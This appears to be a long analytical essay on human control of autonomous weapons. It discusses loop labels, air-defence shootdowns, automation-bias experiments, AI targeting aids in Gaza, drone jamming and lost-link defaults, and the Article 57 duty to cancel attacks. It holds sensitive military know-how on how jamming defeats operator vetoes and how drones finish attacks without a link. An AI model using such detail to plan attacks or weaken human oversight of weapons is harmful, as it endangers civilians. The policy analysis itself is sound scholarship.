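People who want a human decision about each death have a different objection. The ICRC would forbid autonomous weapons that target people but allow ones that attack tanks, which usually have crews. The crew of a disabled tank may be wounded or trying to surrender. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's model, a person would have to approve the attack.

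The case is hardest if the commander did everything right. Suppose the army had closed the road, but the convoy came across the fields to escape shelling. AIV/CAVV would probably find no fault with the commander. It is arguable whether the attack complied with the ICRC's rule about civilians, because the area was empty at launch and the commander had good reason to think it would stay empty. If the drone has a working link, a supervisor can still cancel the attack. If it doesn't, the convoy's safety for the remaining ten minutes depends on the drone's software and any limit the commander set on the number of strikes.

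## Whether the loop labels describe real control

Critics of the loop labels object that people can draw the loop around different decisions, so one weapon can carry several labels. They also object that none of the labels requires the person to be able to do the job. A supervisor watching the drone's video when the convoy arrived would count as on the loop even if the picture were too poor to tell a truck from a troop carrier. Careful wording can remove most of the ambiguity about which decision a label covers, but the evidence on human performance, from air defence and from experiments, is not encouraging.

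### One weapon, several loops

DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argued in *The End of the Loop* that the US Department of Defense should stop using the labels. DiNapoli gave the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The same driver in the same car can be in or on the loop, depending on how the loop is defined. If the loop is driving the car, the driver is in it, because the driver steers and sets the speed. If it is only the control of speed and distance, the driver is on it, watching the system and able to switch it off.

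The US Air Force is developing unmanned aircraft that will fly alongside a crewed fighter and take general orders from its pilot. People disagree about whether this puts the pilot in the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. The former judge James Baker has argued that a human is always in the loop, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. By that reasoning, a drone that searches for two hours without a link to its operator has a human in the loop. Even with a familiar missile such as the AMRAAM, a person can be in the loop at launch and out of it during the flight.

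DiNapoli's more serious objection was that the labels set no minimum for what the person contributes. The American C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds after an operator certifies the target. A former operator described this as pressing a button to authorise the gun, and thought it was close to the limit of what people can react to in so short a time. The label "in the loop" covers both that operator and one who has ten minutes and good video to assess a target.

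The labels also draw attention to the operator and away from the people who designed the controls. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. American transport safety investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli noted, however, that nobody responsible for the system had faced any known consequences.

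### Control spread across an organisation

*Autonomous weapons* (2018), Merel Ekelhof's guest post on the ICRC's blog, describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy, wet night. Before take-off, other people have identified the compound, checked that it is a lawful target, estimated the harm to civilians and chosen GPS-guided bombs. The pilot flies to the release area, where the bomb's computer suggests the best moment to release it, and presses a switch. The pilot typically never sees the compound and does no legal analysis during the flight.

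This pilot is in the loop, since no bomb falls until the pilot presses the switch. But the pilot knows little about the target beyond what was in the briefing. Ekelhof thought asking whether the pilot has meaningful control may be the wrong question. Planners, intelligence officers, lawyers and commanders share the control, and the important question is whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions.

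Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, supported this argument with NATO doctrine and with interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. NATO's targeting process has six phases. Political leaders first set objectives and approve broad sets of targets. The commander turns the objectives into tasks, and staff then analyse, check and rank possible targets, so people may select a target before anyone has considered a weapon for it. Ekelhof reported that intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, so software that helps them could change human control a great deal without being part of a weapon. It could weaken control, or strengthen it by giving people a better picture of the area.

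CNA (2018), an American research organisation, examined recent military operations and also concluded that focusing narrowly on the person who pulls the trigger would not protect civilians adequately. It recommended further safeguards in targeting, policy and testing.

Ekelhof's F-16 example works well partly because the compound could not move and the risk to civilians was low. Sharing control among many people makes the decision before release better informed, but it does not replace a late check of the target area when conditions there change quickly.

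### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) proposed a different standard, mainly as an alternative to "meaningful human control" rather than to the loop labels. They based it on mission command, in which commanders give subordinates the purpose and limits of a task and let them decide how to carry it out. A machine would receive the commander's intent in the same way. Hepworth and colleagues argued that direct control gives up the speed of autonomous systems and relies on communication links that an enemy can disrupt.

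Hepworth and colleagues illustrated the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent, the message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is partway through it. They treated this as the system working properly.

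For an ambulance, it probably is. But suppose an armed drone had orders to report any civilian vehicle within 100 m of its target. If the message failed and the drone relaxed this limit to serve the overall mission, the commander's later approval would not protect the people in the vehicle. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to machines. Human subordinates can often work out which limits their commander would want them to break, but a weapon would need a much stricter rule for what to do when it reaches a limit and cannot contact its commander.

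Command and control are also less distinct than they look. Hepworth and colleagues wrote that meaningful human control assumes a form of micro-management. Heather Roff wrote in an article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that the earliest version of meaningful human control did not involve physical control of the weapon, and that later versions covered the systems, processes and doctrine through which people manage the conduct of war. On Roff's reading, a well-drafted commander's intent could be one means of control.

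### Who acts last

Despite all these objections, the labels still describe one difference, which is whether a person or a machine takes the last necessary step before the effect. An F-16's bomb stays on the aircraft if the pilot faints, but an automatic gun still fires if its supervisor faints. This is why the farm trucks in the earlier comparison survived an operator's indecision under only one of the two rules.

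An inspector can also check this difference easily, by telling the operator to do nothing during a test and seeing whether the weapon fires. No such test exists for "meaningful", "appropriate" or "command". DiNapoli instead proposes that control of a system is generally meaningful if a human can still understand and shape its outcomes. DiNapoli intends this only as a starting point, but it does not specify how much understanding is enough, so it shares the main weakness that DiNapoli found in the loop labels.

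Attaching each label to a particular decision and period would remove most of the ambiguity. A homing missile could have a human in the loop for the launch and off the loop from launch to impact. A driver using cruise control is in the loop for steering and on the loop for braking. Even then, a label doesn't guarantee that the person's approval or veto gives them real control.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

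The two Patriot accidents that Sharkey cited are some of the best-known evidence on how much control such approvals and vetoes give people. During the invasion of Iraq, an American battery shot down the British Tornado in late March 2003, and Patriots shot down the US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Between the two accidents, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the radar's battery.

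*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) draws on the official inquiries to explain what went wrong. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer gives advice and the operators make the critical decisions about firing. In automatic mode, the system can fire by itself once the operators have made it ready, and they have only a few seconds to veto it. Bode and Watts call the automatic mode "human-on-the-loop", but one description they quote has a person still making the final launch decision, which would put that person in the loop.

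The United States used Patriot in automatic mode in the 2003 war to defend against ballistic missiles. That describes the war as a whole, but in the British inquiry's account of the Tornado, the crew launched the missile themselves after the target had met all the criteria. This sounds more like a poor decision to approve an attack than a failure to veto one. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. It sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide.

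The crew had a minute rather than a few seconds, but they had little to check the system's classification against. The inquiry found that the classification criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, not just the threat known to exist in Iraq. It also listed the battery's operation on its own, the identification procedures and the condition of the Tornado's identification equipment among the contributing factors. The army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. Between the two Gulf wars, the army had grown so confident in the automatic mode that it used less experienced crews and trained them less.

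A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the identification system, which had performed poorly in many training exercises.

The two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements in the operation. Eleven is too few to establish a reliable error rate, but the army called the result unacceptable. Afterwards, Patriot crews needed specific permission from the air force before firing. John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for many years, wrote that this took the system "out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. The new rule protected friendly aircraft but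 weakened the defence that the automatic mode was meant to provide.

### Small roles with heavy demands

Bode and Watts examined 28 air-defence systems and studied in detail four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They concluded that automation had left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". The machine does the routine tracking and classifying, while the operator mostly watches but has to recognise the rare case in which the machine is wrong. That takes a better understanding of the system than routine operation does. Hawley and two co-authors made the same point about Patriot, whose automatic mode required more expertise from its crews while the army was giving them less.

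Iran's destruction of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, which killed all 176 people on board, shows how little information and time an operator may have. Iranian forces had attacked bases housing American troops a few hours earlier and were expecting retaliation. According to the Iranian commander, the crew of a Tor-M1 missile system had received several warnings that cruise missiles were coming. The crew lacked good information about civilian air traffic. The operator tried to get permission to fire, could not get through, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. It is unclear whether the system was in manual or automatic mode. Under such conditions, an operator who had to approve the attack might have done no better than one who had to veto it.

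People can also make mistakes when a system gives them correct information. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. Pentagon investigators thought stress was probably a significant factor, and the Navy later redesigned parts of the display. The crew already controlled the weapon, so giving them more power over it would not have helped.

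Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice instead of trusting it too much. Operators should also be able to abort an attack. Bode and Watts considered control at the moment of use decisive, whereas Ekelhof emphasised the decisions that come before it. The Tornado case supports both positions. People made the important mistakes months or years earlier, when they wrote the classification criteria and shortened the training, but the crew were the last people who could have prevented the shootdown.

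Four disasters cannot show how often supervisors fail, because successful vetoes, such as a crew correctly holding fire on an airliner, rarely lead to an inquiry or a headline. Bode and Watts also argued that decades of practice with air defences have made a reduced human role seem normal. This is plausible, but the stricter rule for Patriot after 2003 shows that an army can also increase the human role, at least when the victims are its own side's aircrew.

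### Experiments on people who supervise machines

In experiments, researchers can count failures that accident reports miss. Automation bias can lead a person to overlook a problem because the machine did not report it, or to follow the machine's bad advice despite contrary evidence.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people respond when a usually reliable computer misses a problem or gives wrong advice. They gave 80 students a simple simulated flying task with accurate gauges that all of them could read. Half also had a computer that monitored the gauges and was usually right. When the computer failed to flag a problem, the students who had it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When it gave wrong advice, the students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges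 showed that it was wrong. Mosier and colleagues had already found similar errors among professional airline pilots in a simulator.

People who have been watching a machine do a task are worse at taking over when it fails, which is known as the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task that an expert system, an early form of decision software, partly or fully automated. After the system failed, people who had relied on it more heavily understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively working through information to passively receiving it. This suggests a weakness in human-on-the-loop control, in which the supervisor is passive until a decision becomes urgent.

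*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, published by Colin Holbrook and colleagues in 2024, describes more recent experiments involving military decisions. Participants briefly saw images of targets, some marked as enemies and some as civilians, then identified one of them and decided whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed most of their decisions to match its opinion. About 70 per cent of their initial choices were correct, compared with about 50 per cent after the robot's advice.

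Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also published in 2024. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, some participants received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the adviser was described as highly competent or less competent.

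This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make new operators worse supervisors than no introduction at all, although the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. It also gives some reason to think thorough training helps. Participants in both 2024 studies were students or members of the public, with no experience of the system and no lives at stake. Trained crews might resist bad advice better than these participants did, but they might also resist it less, since Patriot's crews had been told to trust the software and Holbrook's participants had not.

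### Twenty seconds per target

A person in the loop can decide almost as quickly as a Patriot crew even when no incoming missile limits the time available. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the investigation, the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

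The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said such systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently check that each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's directives.

Israel has described another system, the Gospel, in similar terms. In a statement that DiNapoli quotes, the military said that the Gospel gives a recommendation to a human researcher, and that the goal is a full match between the machine's recommendation and the identification people make. One report that DiNapoli cites claimed that the army could now assemble new targets faster than it attacked them.

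These systems are decision aids, not autonomous weapons. They propose targets, people approve them, and other people carry out the attacks. But if the officer's account is accurate, the approval could catch a mistake only when the target was not male. Suppose the system marks 100 people and is wrong about ten, all of them men. A check on whether each target is male would pass all ten. Approving all 100 targets would take about 33 minutes, and taking an hour would not help unless the officer also looked at the evidence against each person.

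Time was short for a different reason than in air defence. A Patriot crew has to decide before a missile arrives, but an officer approving a target from a list can usually take longer, unless commanders want more targets than the staff can examine. Requiring a human in the loop does not prevent this shortage, because an army can comply by asking the same few people to approve more attacks.

### When a veto is real

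In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise when it does. People have more time to think under prior control but more accurate information under real-time control. The researchers recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. They also warn against leaving a decision to a person who lacks the time or information to make it.

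Having enough time to cancel an attack helps a supervisor on the loop only if they are watching. In the earlier timing example, the drone's operator had eight seconds to cancel after an ambulance appeared. If the operator is watching ten such drones and looks at each screen for two seconds in turn, a full round takes 20 seconds. The operator would then fail to see the ambulance in time in about half of cases, even if deciding took no time. Adding drones can therefore leave the operator with a veto in name only, even though the weapon and its label have not changed.

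The supervisor also needs evidence that does not come from the machine's own classification. A second sensor, a list of scheduled flights or a call to an observer might provide it. A symbol marked "hostile" only repeats the conclusion that the supervisor has to check. Finally, supervisors must be free to say no. If commanders reward speed and punish hesitation, people will learn to let doubtful attacks go ahead, and Sharkey's objection to a veto with a short deadline applies in full.

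Armed forces could measure much of this in exercises. They could place airliners, ambulances and friendly aircraft among the targets and count how many attacks on them supervisors cancel before the point of no return. They would also have to count how often supervisors stop the weapon from hitting real missiles, since a crew that vetoes every attack would score perfectly on the first count but fail to protect the ship.

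Records from actual operations could help too. Suppose that tests show a system is wrong about 2 per cent of its targets, and that a unit's supervisors have let all 500 of its attacks go ahead. If the errors are independent, the chance that none of the 500 was a mistake is

$$0.98^{500} \approx 0.00004$$

or about 1 in 24,000. On average, ten of the attacks would have been mistakes. Unless the system works far better in the field than it did in testing, those supervisors had a veto only on paper.

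## What happens when the link to the weapon is lost

A supervisor who is watching closely, has good evidence and is allowed to refuse an attack can still fail to stop it if the order never reaches the weapon. An enemy who jams the link can therefore bring forward the moment when the attack can no longer be cancelled. After that, the outcome depends on what people programmed the weapon to do before launch.

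### Why jamming favours weapons that finish the attack alone

Jamming can block both the satellite signals a drone uses to work out where it is and the control link that carries the pilot's orders to the drone and its video back. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* explained that some Ukrainian drones navigate by landmarks when they lose satellite navigation. But a pilot still can't call off one of these drones if the control link is down.

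Russia and Ukraine each build millions of drones a year, and jammers meant to cut the link between pilot and aircraft have made thousands of them crash, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, steered by a pilot watching video from an onboard camera. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate of most FPV units had fallen to 30 to 50 per cent, and that new pilots might manage only 10 per cent. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the official mainly blamed jamming and predicted a hit rate of about 80 per cent for drones operated by AI.

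At a hit rate of 40 per cent, a unit uses an average of 2.5 drones per hit. At 80 per cent it would use 1.25, while a new pilot at 10 per cent uses ten. An army short of drones and pilots would want the software even if the official's forecast was too optimistic.

Manufacturers also promote autonomy as a defence against jamming. Bode and Watts quote the head of AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade loitering munition, who said more autonomy would "minimize the ability of electronic countermeasures to affect" its weapons.

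Jamming weakens an operator's power to veto an attack more than the power to approve one. With a human in the loop, the operator needs the link only long enough to see the target and approve the attack. If the approval doesn't arrive, the weapon does not attack, so jamming can make it useless. With a human on the loop, the operator needs the link until the attack can no longer be cancelled. If jamming cuts the link before then, the attack goes ahead with the human off the loop, unless the designers have provided for a lost link.

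Besides autonomy, another way to counter jamming is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. The drone has to trail the cable all the way to the target, but while the cable holds, the operator can cancel the attack until the drone is too close to turn away. A Ukrainian drone pilot named Bohdan told Euromaidan Press that he expected drones of this kind to become more common.

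### What the weapon does when contact ends

Suppose the operator chose the target of the drone in case (a). The flight takes 40 seconds, and the link fails after 24. An order takes one second to arrive, and the drone needs three seconds to turn away. As with the expiring approvals described earlier, the drone reacts only after two seconds without contact, so that a brief dropout has no effect.

| What the drone does | Last moment to cancel | Loop label after the link fails |
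|---|---|---|
| Returns | The drone itself breaks off at 26 seconds | As before, because it cannot attack without contact |
| Circles and waits | Depends on when contact resumes | As before, because it cannot attack without contact |
| Destroys itself | The target is safe, but nobody can prevent the explosion after 23 seconds | Off the loop for where it explodes |
| Continues to the chosen target | 23 seconds | In the loop for the choice of target, off the loop until impact |
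| Searches for a new target | 23 seconds, before the drone has selected the new target | Off the loop |

Programming the drone to return when it loses the link protects the target area almost as well as a perfect link does. This fails only if the link goes down in the last five seconds, when the drone detects the loss too late to turn. For any attack that still goes ahead, the operator's last chance to cancel comes no earlier than about 34 seconds, compared with 36 if the link lasts until impact.

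A drone can circle and wait for the link to return only until its battery or fuel runs out. According to Bode and Watts, a Switchblade 300 can stay in the air for about 15 minutes and the larger Phoenix Ghost for up to six hours. The drone also needs one of the other defaults in case the jamming lasts longer than that.

A drone that destroys itself spares the target but may harm people below. This is fairly safe over an empty field and much less safe over a village, and the operator can no longer signal to the drone which one it is over.

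In this example, the point of no return is the same whether the drone is set to continue its attack or to search for a target. A drone that continues is beyond recall for 17 seconds and attacks a target that a person chose, while one that searches may be beyond recall for 20 minutes, and nobody knows what it will attack.

An enemy can exploit the first three defaults by jamming the link, as with the expiring approvals. A drone that waits is also easier to shoot down, and one that destroys itself may explode roughly where the enemy wants. Jamming a drone that continues to its target gains the enemy much less, but it does prevent the operator from cancelling the attack if a bus pulls up beside the target.

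The US Department of Defense addressed lost communications in the 2012 text of its directive, which it replaced in January 2023. If communications failed or degraded, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform was not allowed to select and engage targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". It was still allowed to finish an attack on a target or specific group that an operator had selected. A target that the machine picked and a supervisor did not veto would not seem to qualify, because no operator selected it.

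This rule prevents a semi-autonomous weapon from becoming autonomous when someone jams it, but it doesn't stop the Pentagon from building a weapon that is meant to search without a link. Under the 2012 text, most such weapons needed a senior review, but the deputy secretary of defense could waive all of it except the legal part if there was an urgent military need, which might well include heavy jamming during a war.

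### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine has turned to terminal guidance to keep its drones useful under jamming. According to the newsletter Trench Art, large-scale use began in 2025 for short-range FPV drones and in 2026 for fixed-wing drones, which fly further. Trench Art reports that the software can steer a drone to a precise hit even after the operator has lost contact.

In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex described a 20 km strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank. He said he could not have hit it without the additional guidance.

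A person generally seems to choose the target for these shorter-range drones. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, said in the same Euromaidan Press article that the industry had largely focused on "last mile targeting". The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, wrote that drones with machine-learning functions still need general guidance and analysis from an operator. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, also found that such systems typically do not carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and engaging targets by themselves.

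It is less clear who chooses the target for Ukraine's long-range drones. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) summarised the defence ministry's explanation that an operator flies the drone to a designated target grid. Onboard computers and optical sensors then analyse the surroundings and take over navigation and targeting. "Targeting" could mean attacking a particular building that people had chosen, by matching it to a stored picture, or it could mean searching the grid for any fuel truck to attack.

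It is also uncertain how far from the target the software takes over. The 20 km in Mex's account is the distance of the strike, not the part that the software flew, and a target grid could be almost any size. The distance matters because it determines how long the drone flies itself. At 25 m/s, that is 20 seconds if the software takes over 500 m from the target, and 80 seconds if it takes over at 2 km, which is slightly longer than the high artillery shot described earlier. If the link survives after the takeover, the operator may still be able to watch the approach and cancel.

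An unnamed official predicted the 80 per cent hit rate before the software was in wide use, so it should not count as a result. Trench Art considers the jamming problem largely solved, but Bohdan, whose unit in the 110th Mechanized Brigade had tested AI targeting, called it "raw, unfinished tech" that did not handle moving targets well. They may be describing different stages of a technology that is changing quickly. Even a reliable hit rate would not show how often the drone hit something its pilot had not chosen.

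The problem with moving targets that Bohdan complains about makes it harder to distinguish locking onto a target from searching for one. Suppose a drone locks onto a tank, loses sight of it behind some trees and then locks onto a tractor on the far side. The drone has in effect selected a new target, although nobody designed it to search. A pilot with a working link could notice the switch and call off the attack, but if the link had failed a kilometre earlier, the pilot could do neither and might never learn what the drone hit.

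### What manufacturers claim about aborting an attack

Advertising often blurs the same distinction. Bode and Watts found that the Polish company WB Group offers a "fully autonomous attack mode" on its Warmate munition, but someone has already selected the target. The Israeli company Elbit Systems also calls its SkyStriker fully autonomous, although an operator designates its targets. The Russian KUB seems to have two modes. In one it flies to coordinates an operator has entered, and in the other it looks for objects that match a stored image. Bode and Watts could not establish whether anyone checks the match before the KUB attacks.

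All 24 loitering munitions in Bode and Watts's catalogue appear to be able to navigate by themselves to at least some degree. Public sources describe at least eight as having software that recognises targets or other objects. Public sources also attribute an abort function to most of the munitions, which Bode and Watts describe as applying between the detection of a possible target and the authorisation of the strike.

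If the function works only during that period, it adds little to human approval, because an operator who has not yet authorised a strike can prevent it by doing nothing. Israel Aerospace Industries reportedly claims that the operator of its Harop munition can still abort after selecting a target on video and ordering the attack, and can then attack again with the same munition. The company's description, as Bode and Watts quote it, does not include how late in the final dive the operator can abort.

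An operator's order to abort also has to travel over the datalink. The Kargu-2 and the Switchblade use a line-of-sight link, which hills as well as jammers can break. The Harpy can break off an attack without a link and go back to loitering if the radar it is homing on switches off. This may save a radar crew that switches off in time, but it doesn't let an operator cancel the attack after noticing that the radar is beside a hospital.

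Bode and Watts acknowledge gaps in the public data. An abort function listed in a brochure is therefore weak evidence that crews can stop attacks in combat, especially under heavy jamming.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known report of a weapon attacking without a link comes from the Libyan civil war. In 2021 a UN panel of experts described fighting from March 2020 in which forces on the side of the Government of National Accord used drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" to hunt down supply convoys and retreating troops loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

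The Kargu-2 is a 7 kg Turkish quadcopter that can fly for about 30 minutes. Many news reports presented the episode as the first time a loitering munition had attacked soldiers autonomously. The claim is based on one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages. Bode and Watts point out that the panel did not explicitly state that the Kargu-2s were operating in an autonomous mode, or that their strikes hurt anyone. The panel mentioned significant casualties in the battle, but other weapons were also used.

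The manufacturer, STM, denied the claim. Its chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button, and a spokesperson called the panel's information "speculative, unverified". Before the report appeared, STM had advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes". It later stressed that an operator carries out every strike. Bode and Watts think the company most likely changed only its language, not the drone. Neither the advertising nor the denial is good evidence of what the drone can do, because a company may exaggerate autonomy to attract buyers and play it down under UN scrutiny.

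Even if the drones did attack without a link, they may not have chosen their own targets. In a 2018 promotional video, STM offered an autonomous "fire-and-forget" attack on coordinates that the operator enters. A drone used this way needs no data connection during the attack, but a person has chosen where it will strike. The panel's word "find" suggests a search instead, but its paragraph gives too little detail to settle the matter.

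### Whether jamming makes a power to stop unworkable

People who doubt that an operator must be able to stop every attack can cite the war in Ukraine. If the law required a working link until the last possible second, a drone would have to turn back whenever jamming cut the link, and an army that obeyed would lose attacks its enemy could still carry out. BAE Systems and Horowitz had already argued that weapons must be able to work where communications fail.

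Others reply that a weapon can be safe without a link if its designers choose a safe default. The ICRC allows for this by asking that a weapon be able to destroy or neutralise itself if nobody can deactivate it in time. Bode and Watts go further and urge states to keep humans directly assessing each targeting decision in real time, and to limit how long and over what area these weapons can operate.

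In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp accepted much of the military case. They expected states to take people out of the loop if their survival depended on it, and thought this would probably be lawful. But they argued that commanders need a way back into the loop to override a mistake, because no responsible commander wants a weapon they cannot at least turn off. In their view, commanders who lack that power cannot be held responsible for an errant weapon.

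The Dutch advisers AIV/CAVV drew the opposite conclusion, that a commander who launches a weapon knowing that nobody can stop it is responsible for that decision. Their view seems to handle jamming better, because on Jensen and Sharp's view an enemy could relieve a commander of responsibility by switching on a jammer, even if the commander expected the jamming and launched anyway.

A person also needs working communications to get back into the loop. Jensen and Sharp's example was a Soviet officer who distrusted a computer's warning of incoming missiles and declined to report it. The officer could prevent a disaster by withholding a report, but the operator of a jammed drone has to get an order through to the drone.

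The experience in Ukraine supports letting a drone finish an attack on a chosen target much more than it supports letting one search for targets on its own, because pilots mainly describe losing contact on the way to a target they had already picked. In case (a), the drone is beyond recall for less than half as long as the artillery shell described earlier, which flies for 37 seconds. If 37 seconds is acceptable for the shell, it is hard to object to the drone on timing alone, provided its lock is reliable.

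States could turn this into a rule with a time limit. For example, a drone that loses its link might be allowed to continue only if it would reach the chosen target within 30 seconds, and would otherwise have to return. The drone in case (a), with 16 seconds left when its link fails, could finish the attack, but one that lost contact two minutes away would have to turn back. An enemy could respond by jamming from further away. The attacker might then need a cable or a better radio, or would have to accept that some attacks will fail.

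A time limit works badly for mobile targets far behind the front. People can choose a bridge or a fuel depot before launch, as they do for a cruise missile, but a missile launcher may move several times a day. If no link reaches that far, the army can either send a weapon to search alone or not attack the launcher. Making the drone turn back keeps it from hitting a passing bus, but leaves the launcher able to fire on a city that night.

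## What the duty to cancel an attack requires and what states have agreed

An army that sends a drone beyond radio range to hunt a missile launcher can no longer call it back. Whether this is lawful depends partly on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to cancel an attack in certain circumstances but does not specify whether they must keep the ability to do so. In 2026, diplomats in Geneva argued over much the same question, specifically for autonomous weapons.

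### The precautions in Article 57

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects in military operations. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.

Article 57(2)(b) applies after the decision to attack. Attackers must cancel or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Suspending the attack can be enough. If a bus stops beside a rocket launcher, the attackers may hold fire until the bus has driven on.

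The planning rules apply to particular people, but Article 57 does not specify who must cancel an attack. The natural reading is that the duty falls on anyone able to stop the attack, such as a gunner, a pilot or a supervisor watching a drone's video.

The duty also depends on what attackers learn. If an operator's video feed freezes before an ambulance arrives, the ambulance's presence has not become apparent to the operator, who does not break the rule by letting the attack continue. On its own, this rule would give armies a reason not to monitor their targets. The duty of constant care removes most of that incentive, because a crew that could have watched the target and chose not to would hardly meet that duty.

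What the duty requires depends largely on the meaning of "feasible". Other protocols to the CCW define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A radio link might be feasible on a quiet front but not under heavy jamming.

### Whether attackers must stay able to cancel

On a narrow reading, the duty to cancel an attack binds attackers only while they can still cancel it, since the law can't require the impossible. The wording of Article 57(2)(b) supports this reading, as it covers cancelling an attack but not how to equip a weapon. Practice supports it too, because armies bound by the Protocol have for decades fired shells, which can't be recalled, without other states treating every shot as a breach.

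On a wider reading, attackers must also keep cancellation possible where feasible. Otherwise an army could free its commanders from the duty to cancel by removing a drone's radio, which would leave civilians worse off. This reading rests mostly on the duties to take constant care and to choose weapons and methods with civilians in mind, rather than on the clause on cancelling. For example, if two weapons would destroy the same launcher, choosing the one that can be called off is a precaution.

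Suppose a battery fires at the crossroads described earlier. It fires one shell every 15 seconds, 12 in all, on the high path that takes 76 seconds. A bus arrives 60 seconds after the first shot, and the observer's order to stop reaches the guns ten seconds later. By then the crew have fired five shells, all of which will land after the bus arrives. On either reading, the crew must hold back the other seven if the harm would be excessive, and the narrow reading requires nothing more of them.

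Under the wider reading, an investigator would also ask why the crew chose the high path. On the lower path, which takes 37 seconds, two of the five shells would have landed before the bus arrived and three after. If a hill blocked the lower path, the crew had no feasible alternative. The wider reading affects how crews use ordinary artillery but does not outlaw it, because armies can't practicably fit every shell with a receiver and steering.

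Suppose a drone searches for two hours without a communications link. After 20 minutes, an aid agency phones headquarters to warn that its convoy is about to enter the search area. The danger is now apparent to the attackers, but they cannot cancel the attack. On the narrow reading, they have not broken the duty to cancel, because it ended when they launched the drone. Civilians then depend on the judgements people made before launch.

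On the wider reading, the commander needs a reason for launching a drone that nobody could recall. If the enemy had no jammers and the drone could easily have carried a radio, omitting one looks like a breach. If jamming was heavy, the launch might still be lawful, but the commander would have to consider a shorter search or a drone that breaks off when it loses contact. Even then, the commander could not lawfully launch if the expected harm over the two hours was excessive.

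The wider reading seems the better account of Article 57 as a whole, because it relies on duties that attackers have anyway. Its weakness is that "feasible" is open to argument. A commander can argue that a radio would reveal the drone's position, or that the army had only drones without radios, and an outsider will often struggle to disprove this.

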